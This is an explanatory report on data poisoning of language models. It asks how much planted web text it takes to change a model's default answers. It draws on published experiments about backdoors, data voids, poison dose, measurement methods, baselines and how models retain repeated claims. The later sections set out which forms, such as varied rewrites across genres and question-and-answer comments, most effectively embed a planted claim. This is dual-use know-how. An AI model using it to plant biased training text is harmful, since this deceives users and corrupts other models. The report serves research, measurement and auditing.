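# Text volume, data voids and competing evidence in changing a language model's default answers

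## What it means to change a model's default answer

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Nearly everything it can tell a user about people, companies, products and events comes from a huge collection of writing that its developers gathered, much of it from the public web. Anyone can add to the public web by, for example, editing a Wikipedia article, posting on Reddit or filling their own website with any amount of text (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024, *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*). Some of that writing is used to train the next generation of models and can change their answers.

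Data poisoning means adding text to a model's training data to change its behaviour. Much of the research on it is about hidden behaviours triggered by a secret phrase. A simpler case is changing the model's *default answer*, which is its reply to an ordinary question with no special phrase in the prompt and no web search. A manufacturer would like chatbots to recommend its printers, and a government would like them to repeat its account of a war. Both would need to change the default answer, because they can't count on users to type a secret phrase.

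### From web page to chatbot

Language models process text as *tokens*, which are often whole short words and sometimes fragments of longer ones. A program called a tokenizer splits the text into tokens. Developers state the size of a training collection, or corpus, in tokens, but the count for the same text depends on the tokenizer. The model in *Motif 3* (2026) trained on about 12.5 trillion tokens by its developers' count. Their tokenizer can fit several words into one token, and any of the tokenizers they compared it with would split the same text into more than 15 trillion.

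The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers turn a body of text into a language model. They first collect the text and filter it, removing duplicates and some harmful material. The next stage, *pretraining*, takes weeks or months. The model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that might follow. The training procedure then adjusts the model's *weights*, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that the token that actually followed becomes slightly more probable. After trillions of such steps, the weights hold much of what was in the text, including that Paris is the capital of France and that reviewers complain about a certain brand's ink cartridges. Nobody enters these items individually, and there is no list of them to consult or correct.

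Pretraining produces a *base model*, which continues text. It is awkward to use because it may respond to a question by writing more questions. *Post-training* turns it into an assistant. Developers train it further on example conversations and reward it for responses that people or automatic checks rate as good. Zhang and colleagues note that developers often verify post-training data by hand, but that a pretraining corpus is so large that this is nearly impossible. An outsider's opportunity to influence the model is therefore in pretraining, and text planted there affects ordinary users only if its effect survives post-training.

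DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, pretrained its V4 models on more than 32 trillion tokens. Much of the raw material for training corpora comes from Common Crawl, a foundation that regularly publishes free copies of a large sample of the web. Its October 2026 archive has 2.16 billion pages. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) found in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* that Common Crawl supplies 97% of the documents available for Dolma 3, an openly published training corpus. Wikipedia supplies 0.067%, so most of the text used to train a model has not been overseen by Wikipedia editors.

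### A secret trigger and a changed default

Zhang and colleagues trained models from scratch on both kinds of poison, which makes their experiments a convenient place to see the difference.

One attack used documents that looked like chats. The user's message contained a *trigger*, a specific string of characters, and the assistant replied with random symbols. After post-training, the poisoned models produced gibberish for up to 100% of the prompts that included the string. Without it, their output was no more garbled than that of unpoisoned models. This is called a backdoor, and someone who does not know the string could test the model for months without noticing it.

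Another attack used planted chats with no trigger. In each one, a user asks, in varying words, whether HP or Epson makes the more reliable printer, and the assistant picks HP. The aim is a model that favours HP whoever asks and however they word the question. Here, *untriggered poisoning* means an attack of this kind, and a *planted document* is one written to push a model towards a chosen claim or preference.

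A backdoor affects only users whose prompts contain the trigger string, while a changed default affects everyone who raises the subject. The attacks also differ in how much *competing evidence* they face, meaning training text that supports a different answer to the same question, and this difference matters more for the amount of text required. An attacker can choose a trigger that occurs nowhere else on the web, so the planted documents are the only text in the corpus that bears on what should follow it. HP and Epson, by contrast, have been the subject of decades of reviews, forum complaints, price comparisons and advertising, much of which favours Epson. Untriggered poisoning usually can't avoid such evidence, so the number of documents that installs a backdoor is a poor guide to the number that changes a model's opinion about printers.

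A changed default answer is also harder to detect than a string of random symbols, because a model that recommends HP might be right. Every user can see the recommendation, but nobody can identify it as planted without some idea of what the model would have answered otherwise.

### What the attacker can do

The assumed attacker is an ordinary web user. In Graf and colleagues' version, this person can publish pages, post comments and automate the posting with standard browser tools. The person has no access to the developer's code, machines, training data or weights, and neither knows nor controls which pages a crawler will collect. Some developers have released their filtering software, so an attacker can run planted text through it before posting.

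Zhang and colleagues impose similar limits. Their attacker does not know the model's architecture or tokenizer, cannot influence post-training, and cannot choose when in training the planted documents appear. But they make the attack much easier by assuming that these documents, up to a fixed budget, are already in the corpus. Graf and colleagues do not assume this. Their attacker has to get the text past the crawler and the filters, and succeeds only some of the time. The chance that text on a web page ends up in the final training corpus is its *inclusion probability*. If it were one in a hundred, an attacker would have to place text on about 100,000 pages to get 1,000 planted documents into training. A result that assumes the documents are already in the corpus therefore gives the amount of text a model has to train on, and someone may have to publish far more than that.

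"Attacker" is a term of convenience, because the training procedure processes text without information about why it was written. A marketing department that floods the web with product pages also adds to the same body of text, as does a fan who posts the same praise in forty forums.

### Two ways to count a dose

The *dose* is the number of planted documents or tokens that a model trains on, counting every copy of a repeated document. The *poison share* expresses the dose as planted tokens divided by all training tokens. For example, a thousand planted documents of 500 tokens each contain 500,000 tokens, which is 0.00005% of a trillion-token corpus.

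Both descriptions are correct for any single training run, but they diverge as the corpus grows. The following figures show this for planted documents of 500 tokens.

| Corpus size | Share that 1,000 documents make up | Documents needed for a 0.1% share |
|---|---|---|
| 100 billion tokens | 0.0005% | 200,000 |
| 1 trillion tokens | 0.00005% | 2 million |
| 32 trillion tokens | 0.0000016% | 64 million |

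Zhang and colleagues worked mainly with a corpus of 100 billion tokens in which the attacker's text made up 0.1%. They argued that an attacker could achieve this share, because Wikipedia made up 4.3% of the corpus they drew on and earlier research had estimated that an attacker could alter at least 6.5% of Wikipedia, or about 0.27% of the whole corpus. This argument depends on a single, heavily used source. An attacker who had to spread text across the general web would need tens of millions of documents to make up 0.1% of a current corpus.

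Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, objected to measuring poisoned text as a share of the training data. Larger models train on more text, so if an attack needed a fixed share, poisoning would become less practical as models grew. They held the number of poisoned documents constant instead, and 250 were enough to install a gibberish backdoor at every model size they tried. The backdoor relied on a trigger for which there was no competing evidence. Their experiment did not test whether a count is also the right measure for changing default answers.

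A count of documents means little unless one knows how long they are. The planted documents of Souly and colleagues averaged 1,680 tokens, while the question-and-answer comments that Graf and colleagues used to test crawling and filtering averaged 37.5 words. So 250 of the planted documents hold about thirty times as much text as 250 of the comments.

### Data voids and the long tail

The amount of competing evidence varies enormously by subject, and search engine researchers had a term for subjects with little of it, "data void", before anyone applied it to language models. Michael Golebiewski, who worked on Microsoft's search engine Bing, coined it in 2018. In Data & Society's *Making Sense of Data Voids*, his co-author danah boyd recalled that the two had noticed people building up material around novel search terms. These people were trying to surround the term with content that drew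 curious searchers further in, and did not seem to want visitors for any single website, as a new brand would.

*Data Voids* (Golebiewski and boyd, 2018) uses the term "data void" for searches where the available relevant data is "limited, non-existent, or deeply problematic". A search for basketball has a practically endless supply of pages to draw on, while a random string of letters returns nothing because no page contains it. Between these extremes is a long tail of terms with a few pages each, such as Harrold-Oklaunion, a place of roughly 500 people in Texas. Bing and Google both reported tens of thousands of results for it, but the first page was mostly automatically generated weather, property and directory listings. Golebiewski and boyd judged that someone could get a new site onto that page with a little writing and some basic search optimisation. They also classified voids by whether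 they arose from breaking news, loaded search terms or ordinary prejudice.

A *data void* is a subject or search term on which little or no reliable text exists, and the *long tail* is the many facts and entities that each appear in only a few documents. It is reasonable to apply the idea of a data void to language models, but pretraining works differently from search. A search engine ranks pages, and a planted page rises in a void because there is little to rank above it. Pretraining doesn't rank pages; it adjusts the model's weights on whatever text it is given. A few hundred planted documents would probably still have more influence where the corpus holds ten others on the subject than where it holds ten million, but this needs to be tested by experiment.

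A data void is better thought of as belonging to a question than to a name. A great deal has been written about HP, but there may be very little about how one discontinued HP printer handles thick envelopes. A rival printer maker could fill that void without having to outweigh everything else written about HP.

Golebiewski and boyd wanted good material, or in this report's terms competing evidence, to fill data voids. They did not think search companies could solve the problem by deleting bad pages, because new ones would replace them.

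### Stored in the weights or found by search

A chatbot can repeat a planted claim that its model was never trained on. Bengio and colleagues distinguish a *model*, such as GPT-5, from a *system*, such as ChatGPT, which combines models with a chat interface, web access and other components. When the system searches the web, it adds text from the pages it finds to the model's prompt, and the model uses that text to write an answer without any change to its weights.

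This route, called retrieval, can require very little planted text. For *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026) published one page for each of 56 data voids, and their material appeared in 31% of the answers they collected from three web-searching chatbots. They excluded training-data poisoning, so this figure can't be used to estimate how much planted text it takes to change a default answer.

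The two routes also differ in when they take effect and how long they last. A planted page can affect searches as soon as a search engine indexes it, and the effect ends when the page disappears or better pages displace it. A claim can't enter the weights until a training run includes it. It then stays there, regardless of what happens to the original page, until further training overwrites it or the developer replaces the model. One page can work through both routes, first by appearing in search results and later by being crawled for training data.

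When a chatbot uses search, a tester can miss a poisoned default because the search results are good, or mistake a sound model for a poisoned one because it retrieved a bad page. The obvious way to check is to ask the same question with search switched off.

### Corpus size or competing evidence

Suppose 1,000 planted documents are enough to change a model's default answer about a product when the training corpus holds one trillion tokens, and the developer then trains a new model on 32 trillion. The attacker would now need 32,000 documents if the effect depends on the planted documents' share of the corpus, but still only 1,000 if it depends on their number.

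Competing evidence complicates this. Under the simplest rule, planted text has to reach some fixed proportion of the text that supports the other answer. For a famous printer brand, a corpus 32 times as large probably contains far more competing text, perhaps 32 times as much, so the attacker needs more planted text, as if its share of the corpus determined the outcome. For an obscure product, the extra 31 trillion tokens may contain nothing on the subject. The attacker then needs no more text than before, as if the absolute count determined the outcome. An experiment that varies only the size of the corpus could therefore support either view, depending on the product its designers picked. To separate the explanations, researchers have to vary, or at least measure, the amount of text on the subject.

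Outsiders can seldom measure how much competing evidence a released model was trained on. Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, audited the documentation of 41 releases of models with publicly downloadable weights. Thirty-seven met the audit's standard for disclosing the size of their training data, and three met it for disclosing which kinds of source the data came from. Even a full breakdown by source would not show how many documents compare two printers. Researchers can count such documents where developers release the corpus itself, but otherwise the number is almost never public.

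The question is therefore whether the dose needed to change a default answer depends on corpus size, the amount of competing evidence, or both.

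## Measuring a model's default answer before and after

To find out how much text it takes to change a default answer, researchers need a way to measure whether the answer has changed and by how much. A language model assigns a probability to every possible reply, and a chatbot usually draws one at random according to those probabilities. Planted text can shift the probabilities considerably before any user notices, so researchers often measure them directly instead of relying on a few replies. They can do this in several ways, and a model that looks heavily poisoned by one measure can look untouched by another.

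### The preference score

For their product comparisons, Zhang and colleagues gave the model a question and computed the probability of two replies, such as "HP makes more ink-efficient printers than Epson" and the same sentence with the names swapped. The attack succeeded on a question if the planted version had the higher probability. The *preference score* is the percentage of questions on which the attack succeeded.

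The test questions have to be new to the model, or a high score might only mean that it memorised the planted documents. Zhang and colleagues generated 50 questions for each pair of rivals, used 40 in the planted chats and held back ten for testing. Graf and colleagues wrote 60 by hand for each of three pairs, such as Boeing and Airbus, and held back 20.

Swapping the names is a good control. Both sentences contain the same words, so a rare word or an awkward phrase should lower both probabilities by a similar amount. Researchers can also compute the score for a base model, which might not reply to a question.

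The score counts only wins and losses. If a model goes from favouring Epson by 90–10 to favouring it by 55–45, its score does not change, but a shift from 51–49 to 49–51 flips the result. The score also compares only the two sentences, so it can't show when the model is more likely to recommend a Canon.

### The log-likelihood difference

A measure that keeps the margin comes from Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026), in *Layer of Truth*. They put Qwen2.5 models through *continued pretraining*, which is further next-token training of an already pretrained model on new text. The new text gave true and false answers to simple questions, such as whether the capital of France is Paris or Marseille. For each question they computed

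Δ = log p(true answer | question) − log p(false answer | question)

where p(answer | question) is the probability that the model writes exactly that answer after that question. For an answer of several tokens, it is the product of the probabilities of each token given everything before it. A positive Δ means that the true answer is more probable, and a negative Δ means that the false one is.

A model might give Paris a probability of 0.60 and Marseille 0.15. Δ, the natural logarithm of the ratio between them, is then about 1.4. If planted text changes the probabilities to 0.45 and 0.30, Δ falls to about 0.4, but the preference score would not change because Paris is still more probable.

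Answer length can distort the result. Every extra token multiplies the probability by a number below one, so longer answers tend to be less probable whatever they assert. Summing log-probabilities over all the answer's tokens still penalises longer answers, although Churina and colleagues write that it makes answers of different lengths comparable. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, reports a case in which the false answers were on average 0.58 tokens shorter than the true ones. The models appeared to favour falsehood slightly, but roughly half of that apparent preference disappeared when Krestnikov compared only answers of equal length. Averaging over tokens instead of summing can favour long answers full of predictable words.

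Some multiple-choice tests look only at the probability of the first token, which should be the letter of the chosen option. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (2025) gives the example of a reply that begins "A possible answer could be C", which this method records as A. The error can be large. In *Look at the Text* (2024), one version of Google's Gemma model scored 30.2% on a knowledge test when graded by first token and 50.8% when graded by its written answer.

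### Sorting written answers

Churina and colleagues also let the models write replies and classified each one as correct, planted or ambiguous. A reply was ambiguous if it matched neither answer or expressed no clear preference. They asked for each fact in ten formats, including a direct question, a sentence to complete, a yes/no question and a request for a single word.

Sorting replies into correct, planted and ambiguous is the closest of the measures to what a user sees. The ambiguous category keeps a fall in correct answers from being mistaken for a rise in planted ones. After the training on false claims, correct answers became rarer in both English and Russian. More of the English replies gave the planted answer, while more of the Russian replies were ambiguous.

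The ambiguous category, which typically held 25–35% of replies in these experiments, combines different kinds of reply. Some don't settle on an answer, while others ignore the requested format and ramble. For a product question, the category would also include "both brands are good, it depends on your needs", although that is a clear default answer. A study of recommendations should probably count such replies separately.

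### How probabilities can shift while the reply stays the same

In this hypothetical example, a user asks a chatbot whether HP or Epson makes the more reliable printer, before and after someone plants text in favour of HP. The probabilities below are invented.

| Reply | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Both are reliable | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Epson | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| HP | 0.08 | 0.12 |

On this question, the preference score changes from a loss for HP to a win, and the log-likelihood difference between Epson and HP goes from about 0.4 to −0.4. But the most probable reply is still that both are reliable, and about four more users in every hundred get a recommendation for HP than before. A headline saying that planted text had "flipped the model's preference" would therefore mislead most readers, even though the score did flip.

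Research on model editing, which alters a model's weights directly to change a single fact, shows that tests can greatly overstate how often a model will give the new answer on its own. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) found that such edits succeeded about 96% of the time on the usual tests, but only 38.5% of the time when the models had to write their own answers to realistic questions. The usual tests supplied the correct earlier tokens at each step, so an early mistake could not affect the rest of the answer. They also cut off the output at the length of the right answer, which hid the false statements that some edited models went on to make after answering correctly.

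Editing differs from poisoning, so these figures can't be used to convert one kind of result into the other. But the tester also supplies the whole sentence when measuring the preference score. A rise in that score is evidence that training changed the weights, but testers need the model's written replies to establish whether training changed its default answer.

### When the wrong answers are split

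Suppose half the documents on some question give the true answer and the other half are divided evenly among five errors. A model that reproduces these frequencies gives the true answer a probability of 0.5 and each error 0.1. Half of its probability is on false answers, as in the training text, but it seems to strongly prefer the truth in a pairwise test because the true answer is five times as likely as each error.

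Krestnikov's remedy is to compare the true answer with all the false ones together:

share = p(true) ÷ [p(true) + the sum of p(false) over every false variant]

In the example, this is 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 5 × 0.1), or 0.5. The model has no bias toward the truth beyond what the documents contained.

Krestnikov trained small models on mathematical problems, half of them with a correct solution and half with a wrong one. When all the wrong solutions to a type of problem followed the same false rule, the models ranked the correct solution higher in 47% of pairs. When the wrong solutions were divided between two false rules, that rose to 79%. The models gave the correct solution a 48% share of the probability in both cases, so the apparent gain in truthfulness came entirely from splitting the rest between two wrong solutions.

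Splitting can also exaggerate the success of poisoning, because an attacker repeats one claim while the competing evidence may support several different answers. Suppose a model asked for the best printer brand gives HP a probability of 0.3, Epson, Canon and Brother 0.2 each, and everything else 0.1. HP wins every pairwise comparison, yet 70% of randomly drawn replies recommend something else. Collecting written answers does not fully solve this. Many tests set the model to choose the most probable token every time, which here would raise the HP recommendation rate from 30% to 100% without any change to the weights.

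The share is a fairer measure, but it requires a list of every possible wrong answer. Krestnikov could generate this list for mathematical problems, which averaged 12 possible wrong solutions each in one set. For Wikipedia paragraphs with one name replaced, the list had about 2,800 entries, and a model trained only on true paragraphs gave the correct version 5.6% of the total. Product recommendations are easier because a tester can list the main brands.

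### Clean baselines

These numbers are hard to interpret without a *clean baseline*, a model trained in the same way but without the planted documents. On a test between two brands, where 50% would mean no preference, Graf and colleagues' clean models scored between 51.3% and 56.5% in favour of the brands that the attacker was going to promote. Ordinary web text may already favour Boeing over Airbus, or the test sentences may read more naturally with one name first.

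The choice of baseline matters most for small doses. At the lowest dose, the smallest model scored 58.2% after post-training, about eight points above an even split but less than two above its clean twin. The twin also has to be the same size, because clean scores varied with model size.

Further training on any text changes a model somewhat, so measuring the same model before and after continued pretraining is not a substitute for using a control. Churina and colleagues compared their poisoned models with controls trained for equally long on unpoisoned text. The controls' scores on a test of commonsense reasoning changed slightly, and in a plain before-and-after comparison that change would have looked like an effect of the false claims.

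### Wording, order and repeated sampling

A baseline helps only if both models get the same questions in the same form, and one form is not enough. Kamal, Patwary and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent*, gave four families of models many versions of the same multiple-choice items and calculated how often the versions produced the most common answer. This consistency was 0.913 when the instruction was reworded, 0.808 when the layout was changed and 0.407 when the options were reordered. Answers to questions about opinions and values were less stable than answers to factual ones, which makes a preference between brands harder to measure.

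Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of this sensitivity comes from crude scoring. They asked Google's Gemma-2 science questions using 12 differently worded templates. When they scored the probabilities of the answer options, its accuracy ranged from 25% to 90%, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. The standard deviation fell to half a point when a second language model read the written answers and judged whether they were correct. Human annotators largely agreed with the second model's judgments.

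The two findings are compatible. Hua and colleagues varied the instructions and answer format on questions with known answers, and did not test opinions. Their result is a good reason to read written answers instead of matching option letters, but the order of the options can still affect the answer, so a tester should ask "HP or Epson?" as often as "Epson or HP?".

The format of the test questions can also confound poisoning experiments. Graf and colleagues tested each base model in the format of its own planted text, so a model trained on question-and-answer comments got questions laid out like those comments. After post-training, they used the assistant's standard chat format. Some of the weakening they saw after post-training could therefore be due to the change of format.

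Chance also affects the results. If a chatbot recommends HP in 30% of its replies, a tester who asks once probably won't see that recommendation. Small changes take many repeats to detect. In the invented example above, a tester would need nearly 900 replies from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise from 8% to 12% at the usual 5% significance level.

### Auditing without a clean twin

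Outsiders who suspect that a commercial chatbot has learned from planted text have no otherwise identical model, trained without that text, to compare it with. They have to use imperfect substitutes and keep web search off throughout testing.

One substitute is an older version of the model. If a wave of pages praising HP appeared in early 2026, a model whose training data ended in 2025 can't have learned from them, while one with a later cut-off can. The newer model will differ in many other ways too, so it makes sense to also ask both models about pairs of brands that nobody has been promoting. A change confined to HP would be suspicious but not proof, since HP's printers may have improved.

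Developers can also change the model behind a public name. In *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026) gave a political questionnaire to three generations of OpenAI models and two competing models, and recorded the exact model identifier returned with every reply. They asked each question four times in English, Spanish and French. Switching from English to another language reversed four or five of the ten pairwise rankings of the models, so a difference between versions that appears in English may not hold in Spanish.

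Researchers can also compare a model's answers across languages, because planted text may be common in one language and rare in another. In *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models*, Chupilkin (2026) gave GPT, Claude and Gemini models ten pairs of opposing statements about the war in Ukraine in 112 languages, ten times each. Subtracting agreement with one side's statements from agreement with the other's cancels any general tendency to agree more in a particular language. Translation remains a weak point. Levy Yeyati and colleagues found that wording and the choice of questionnaire could change the size of a language difference and sometimes its direction.

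An auditor can do better with access to an earlier version of the model. *Localize-and-Detect* (Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea, 2026) compares a fine-tuned model, one trained further on example tasks, with its base model. The method first finds the three kinds of task on which the two models' next-token probabilities differ most. The five most probable tokens at each position are enough for this step. Harmless fine-tuning also shifts these probabilities, so the method then samples replies and searches for wording that recurs in the fine-tuned model's output but never appears in the base model's.

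This method works for text planted during fine-tuning. If the planted text was in the pretraining corpus, the base model has already been trained on it and is no longer a clean comparison. It would also be hard to detect a changed preference between familiar brands this way, because the method relies on finding new words, and "HP" would already be in the question.

A clear difference between versions or languages does not show what caused it. Chupilkin did not trace the differences to particular training texts, and writes that doing so would require examining those texts and testing how changes to them alter the model's responses. For a commercial model, usually only the developer can do that.

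## How repeated exposure puts a claim into the weights

One planted document has little effect on a model. Training on it adjusts the weights so that its claim becomes slightly more probable, but training on millions of other documents then undoes part of that gain. The claim can become the model's default answer only if repeated exposure raises its probability faster than the text in between lowers it.

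### Invented facts in OLMo

Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, measured how much a model learns from exposure to a claim and how much it later forgets. They used OLMo, a family of models whose developers publish the training data, its order and many checkpoints (copies of the weights saved partway through training). They resumed pretraining from checkpoints at about 170 billion, 500 billion and 1.5 trillion tokens, and inserted passages about invented subjects, such as the fortieth government of Mars, so that there was no competing evidence.

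Of the 120 passages, the model trained on 40 once, 40 ten times in identical words, and 40 ten times with a different wording each time. Repeats came 100 steps apart. In each step, the training procedure processes a batch of text and then adjusts the weights once. Each batch held 2,048 sequences of 2,048 tokens, or about 4.2 million tokens.

The test sentences had their last few words missing. Some came straight from a passage, some reworded it, and some required combining several of its facts. At each step Chang and colleagues recorded ℓ, the log-probability of the missing words. It jumped after every encounter and then sank. The peak came a little late, because the training procedure spreads the effect of each batch over several steps, so they took the highest value within 50 steps. They called the size of the jump *effectivity*:

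effectivity = ℓ(at the peak) − ℓ(just before the encounter)

Effectivity was higher in the model with 7 billion weights (7B) than in the one with 1 billion (1B). It did not improve during pretraining, so a passage added about as much after 170 billion tokens as after 1.5 trillion. The first encounter with a passage added the most, and later ones added roughly equal amounts.

*Retainability* is the fraction of the total gain that remains t steps after the last peak:

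retainability = [ℓ(t steps after the last peak) − ℓ(before the first encounter)] ÷ [ℓ(at the last peak) − ℓ(before the first encounter)]

This measure starts at 1 and reaches 0 when the missing words are no more probable than they were before the model trained on the passage. Both measures are based on probabilities, and Chang and colleagues did not examine what the models wrote, so we can't tell from their results how many encounters it takes to change a default answer.

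### How quickly the gain fades

Forgetting was fast at first and then slowed. Each tenfold increase in the number of steps removed about the same fraction of the gain, which Chang and colleagues described with a decay constant, a:

change in retainability between steps t₁ and t₂ ≈ −a × log(t₂ ÷ t₁)

A larger a means faster forgetting. For the 7B model at the 500-billion-token checkpoint, they found these values:

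| Test sentence | Verbatim copies | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|
| Copied from the passage | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| Reworded | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| Combining several facts | 0.20 | 0.15 |

Verbatim copies produced larger jumps than paraphrases, but the model forgot them faster, and both ended up at a similar level. Paraphrases had a small and inconsistent advantage in this experiment. At the last checkpoint, the 7B model forgot both at the same rate (0.21) when tested on reworded sentences, and the 1B model at 500 billion tokens forgot paraphrases slightly faster.

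The logarithm in Chang and colleagues' paper must be base 10, although they do not state the base. They place complete forgetting at a log(tokens) value of about 11. With natural logarithms, that would be roughly 60,000 tokens, fewer than the 4.2 million in a single training step.

Suppose the model gives an invented claim a probability of 1 in 10,000, and ten verbatim copies raise it to 1 in 100. The table applies the fitted line for sentences copied from the passage. For comparison, the last column shows the fraction of the gain that would remain after ten paraphrases.

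| Steps since the last peak | Gain kept, verbatim | Probability of the claim | Gain kept, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1 in 100 | 100% |
| 10 | 85% | 1 in 200 | 79% |
| 100 | 60% | 1 in 630 | 58% |
| 1,000 | 35% | 1 in 2,000 | 37% |
| 10,000 | 10% | 1 in 6,300 | 16% |

The verbatim gain would disappear after about 25,000 steps, or 105 billion tokens. An eleventh copy at step 1,000 would therefore build on a third of the earlier gain, and one at step 30,000 would build on none of it.

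### The learnability threshold

Chang and colleagues infer that there is a *learnability threshold*, the longest gap between encounters with a claim at which the model's gains still accumulate. If the gap is longer, the model loses each gain before the next encounter, and further training does not help.

Their estimates for reworded sentences, which are closer to what users ask, put complete forgetting at about 90 billion tokens. To recur before it is forgotten, a claim would have to appear at least 11 times in a corpus of one trillion tokens and about 350 times in one of 32 trillion. These are minimums for any lasting progress, and changing the default answer could take far more. Because the minimums grow in proportion to the corpus, a learnability threshold would make the poison share matter even for a claim that no other document contradicts.

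The exact figure is doubtful. The measurements covered only about 1,500 steps after the insertions ended, and the estimated point where the line reaches zero is about 15 times further out. Chang and colleagues also fitted the line after ten encounters in fairly quick succession, and the effect of a single isolated encounter may fade differently. They caution that the real threshold probably varies with the type of fact and the number of related facts in the corpus.

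The cutoff may not be sharp either. In *Memorization Without Overfitting* (2022), models' memory of a specific batch of text declined towards a baseline and levelled off. The baseline was higher in larger models, and slightly higher for text the model had trained on more often. If some trace always remains, even widely spaced encounters could add up, though very slowly. Evidence from finished models can't settle whether there is a sharp cutoff. In *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) found a correlation of 0.93 between the logarithm of a fact's frequency and the chance that OLMo-7B recalled it. Gradual accumulation would explain that correlation as well as a threshold would.

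The estimate is also very sensitive to batch size. When Chang and colleagues cut the batch from 2,048 sequences to 128, the point of complete forgetting for reworded sentences fell to around 3 billion tokens, roughly a thirtieth of what it had been. Much of this drop occurs because a batch one-sixteenth the size means 16 times as many weight updates for the same amount of text, and each update can undo some of the gain. Forgetting per update was also somewhat faster. At that batch size, the minimum for a 32-trillion-token corpus would be more than 10,000 encounters instead of 350. An attacker can't choose the batch size and usually won't know it.

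### Why varied wording makes a claim retrievable

A model can memorise a sentence perfectly and still be unable to answer a question about it. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, showed this with biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each six-sentence biography gave the person's birth date, birthplace, university, subject, employer and place of work. After pretraining a small model on all the biographies, they trained it further on questions and answers about half the people and tested it on the other half.

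When Allen-Zhu and Li trained a model on one biography per person, with the facts always in the same order, it could reproduce the text almost flawlessly but answered only 9.7% of the test questions correctly. More training did not help, and a larger model also failed after 1,350 passes through the biographies. Giving each person five differently worded biographies raised accuracy to 41%, and shuffling the sentences as well raised it to 96.6%.

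To explain the difference, the researchers trained a simple classifier to predict a person's employer from the model's internal state at various points in the biography. When the model had been trained on a single fixed version of each biography, the classifier was right about 2% of the time until the word just before the employer's name, where it became almost perfect. The model had linked the employer to the whole preceding text, in effect to "born on 2 October 1996, studied communications at MIT", which a user's question doesn't contain. When the model had been trained on varied and shuffled biographies, the classifier was nearly perfect straight after the person's name, which a question does contain.

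Likewise, a thousand differently worded texts are more likely to teach a model to link a planted claim to a printer's name than a thousand copies of one press release. The copies might teach the model to complete the press release, and developers remove many exact duplicates before training. Zhang and colleagues varied the wording of the HP question in their planted chats.

Question-and-answer text seems especially useful for teaching a model to recall facts. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed questions about half of the people into pretraining, instead of adding them afterwards, the model correctly answered 86.6% of questions about the other half, even though each person had only one biography. Comments planted as questions and answers might therefore influence a model more than an article of the same length.

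An attacker may not have to supply all of the variation. Allen-Zhu and Li added five varied biographies of each of another 100,000 people to the training data. Accuracy on the original people, whose own biographies had not changed, rose from 4.4% to 86.8%. The model had apparently learned from the added biographies to attach such facts to names. Adding ordinary books and encyclopedia text did not have this effect, so the varied examples probably need to resemble the planted text. Product reviews on the web are plentiful and varied, so a model trained on them may already be good at attaching opinions to product names.

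### Paraphrases, reformulations and batch size

Allen-Zhu and Li found a very large benefit from varied wording, while Chang and colleagues found little. Lee, Huang and colleagues attribute the disagreement to batch size in *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?* (2026). Each of Allen-Zhu and Li's batches contained 96 sequences of 512 tokens, less than an eightieth of the text in one of OLMo's batches.

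Lee and colleagues continued pretraining OLMo-2 models on research papers, court opinions and medical case reports that were too recent to be in the original corpus. At small batch sizes, repeating a document verbatim helped for about 20 exposures, after which the model overfitted and its performance fell sharply. With paraphrases, it kept improving until about 40 exposures. Larger batches included more unrelated text with each copy, which also prevented the overfitting. By a batch size of 256 sequences, verbatim repetition did nearly as well as paraphrasing. In the 1B model, paraphrasing slightly reduced performance at small batch sizes.

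Batch size is probably only part of the explanation. Allen-Zhu and Li tested answers to questions, while Chang and colleagues measured the probabilities of missing words. OLMo had also trained on a lot of varied web text before Chang and colleagues added their own, and the celebrity result suggests that such training reduces the need for variation in the new text.

Lee and colleagues got better results from rewriting documents as blog posts, textbook chapters and sets of questions and answers than from paraphrasing them. These genres explain the content from different angles, whereas a paraphrase only changes the words. In a run with the 7B model that kept OLMo-2's original settings, including a batch of 1,024 sequences, they compared equal amounts of text on each document and tested the model with multiple-choice questions.

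| Training text | Facts stated in the document | Conclusions drawn from it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.3% | 41.3% |
| Verbatim copies | 37.2% | 42.1% |
| Original and nine paraphrases | 37.5% | 41.7% |
| Other genres only | 42.3% | 50.9% |

Verbatim copies were still better at making the document's exact phrases more probable, but the multiple-choice results are more relevant to changing default answers, because users don't ask questions in the words of the source. The advantage of other genres was almost absent at 1B and grew with model size up to 32B. Of the eleven setups Lee and colleagues tried for generating the rewrites, the best used a fairly small model that knew less about the subjects than any other they measured. A coordinated campaign of reviews, forum answers and buying guides could therefore change default answers more per word than the same article reworded many times, and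 an attacker could generate it cheaply.

Varied wording may also affect how well a model retains facts it learned earlier. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) taught a 4B model twenty invented facts, one after another. When they taught each fact by repeating a single statement, the model at the end answered 1% of questions about the earlier facts correctly. When they used 24 varied examples per fact, it answered 46% correctly.

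In a further test, O'Neill and colleagues separately varied the wording of an early fact and of the ten facts that followed it. The early fact's wording made no clear difference to whether the model retained it. The model answered 44–48% of questions about the early fact correctly when the later facts were worded in varied ways, compared with 8–9% when their wording was repetitive. Other people write nearly all of the later text in pretraining, so an attacker would have little control over this kind of forgetting. But the researchers trained the model on one fact at a time with no ordinary text mixed in, which is much harsher than pretraining.

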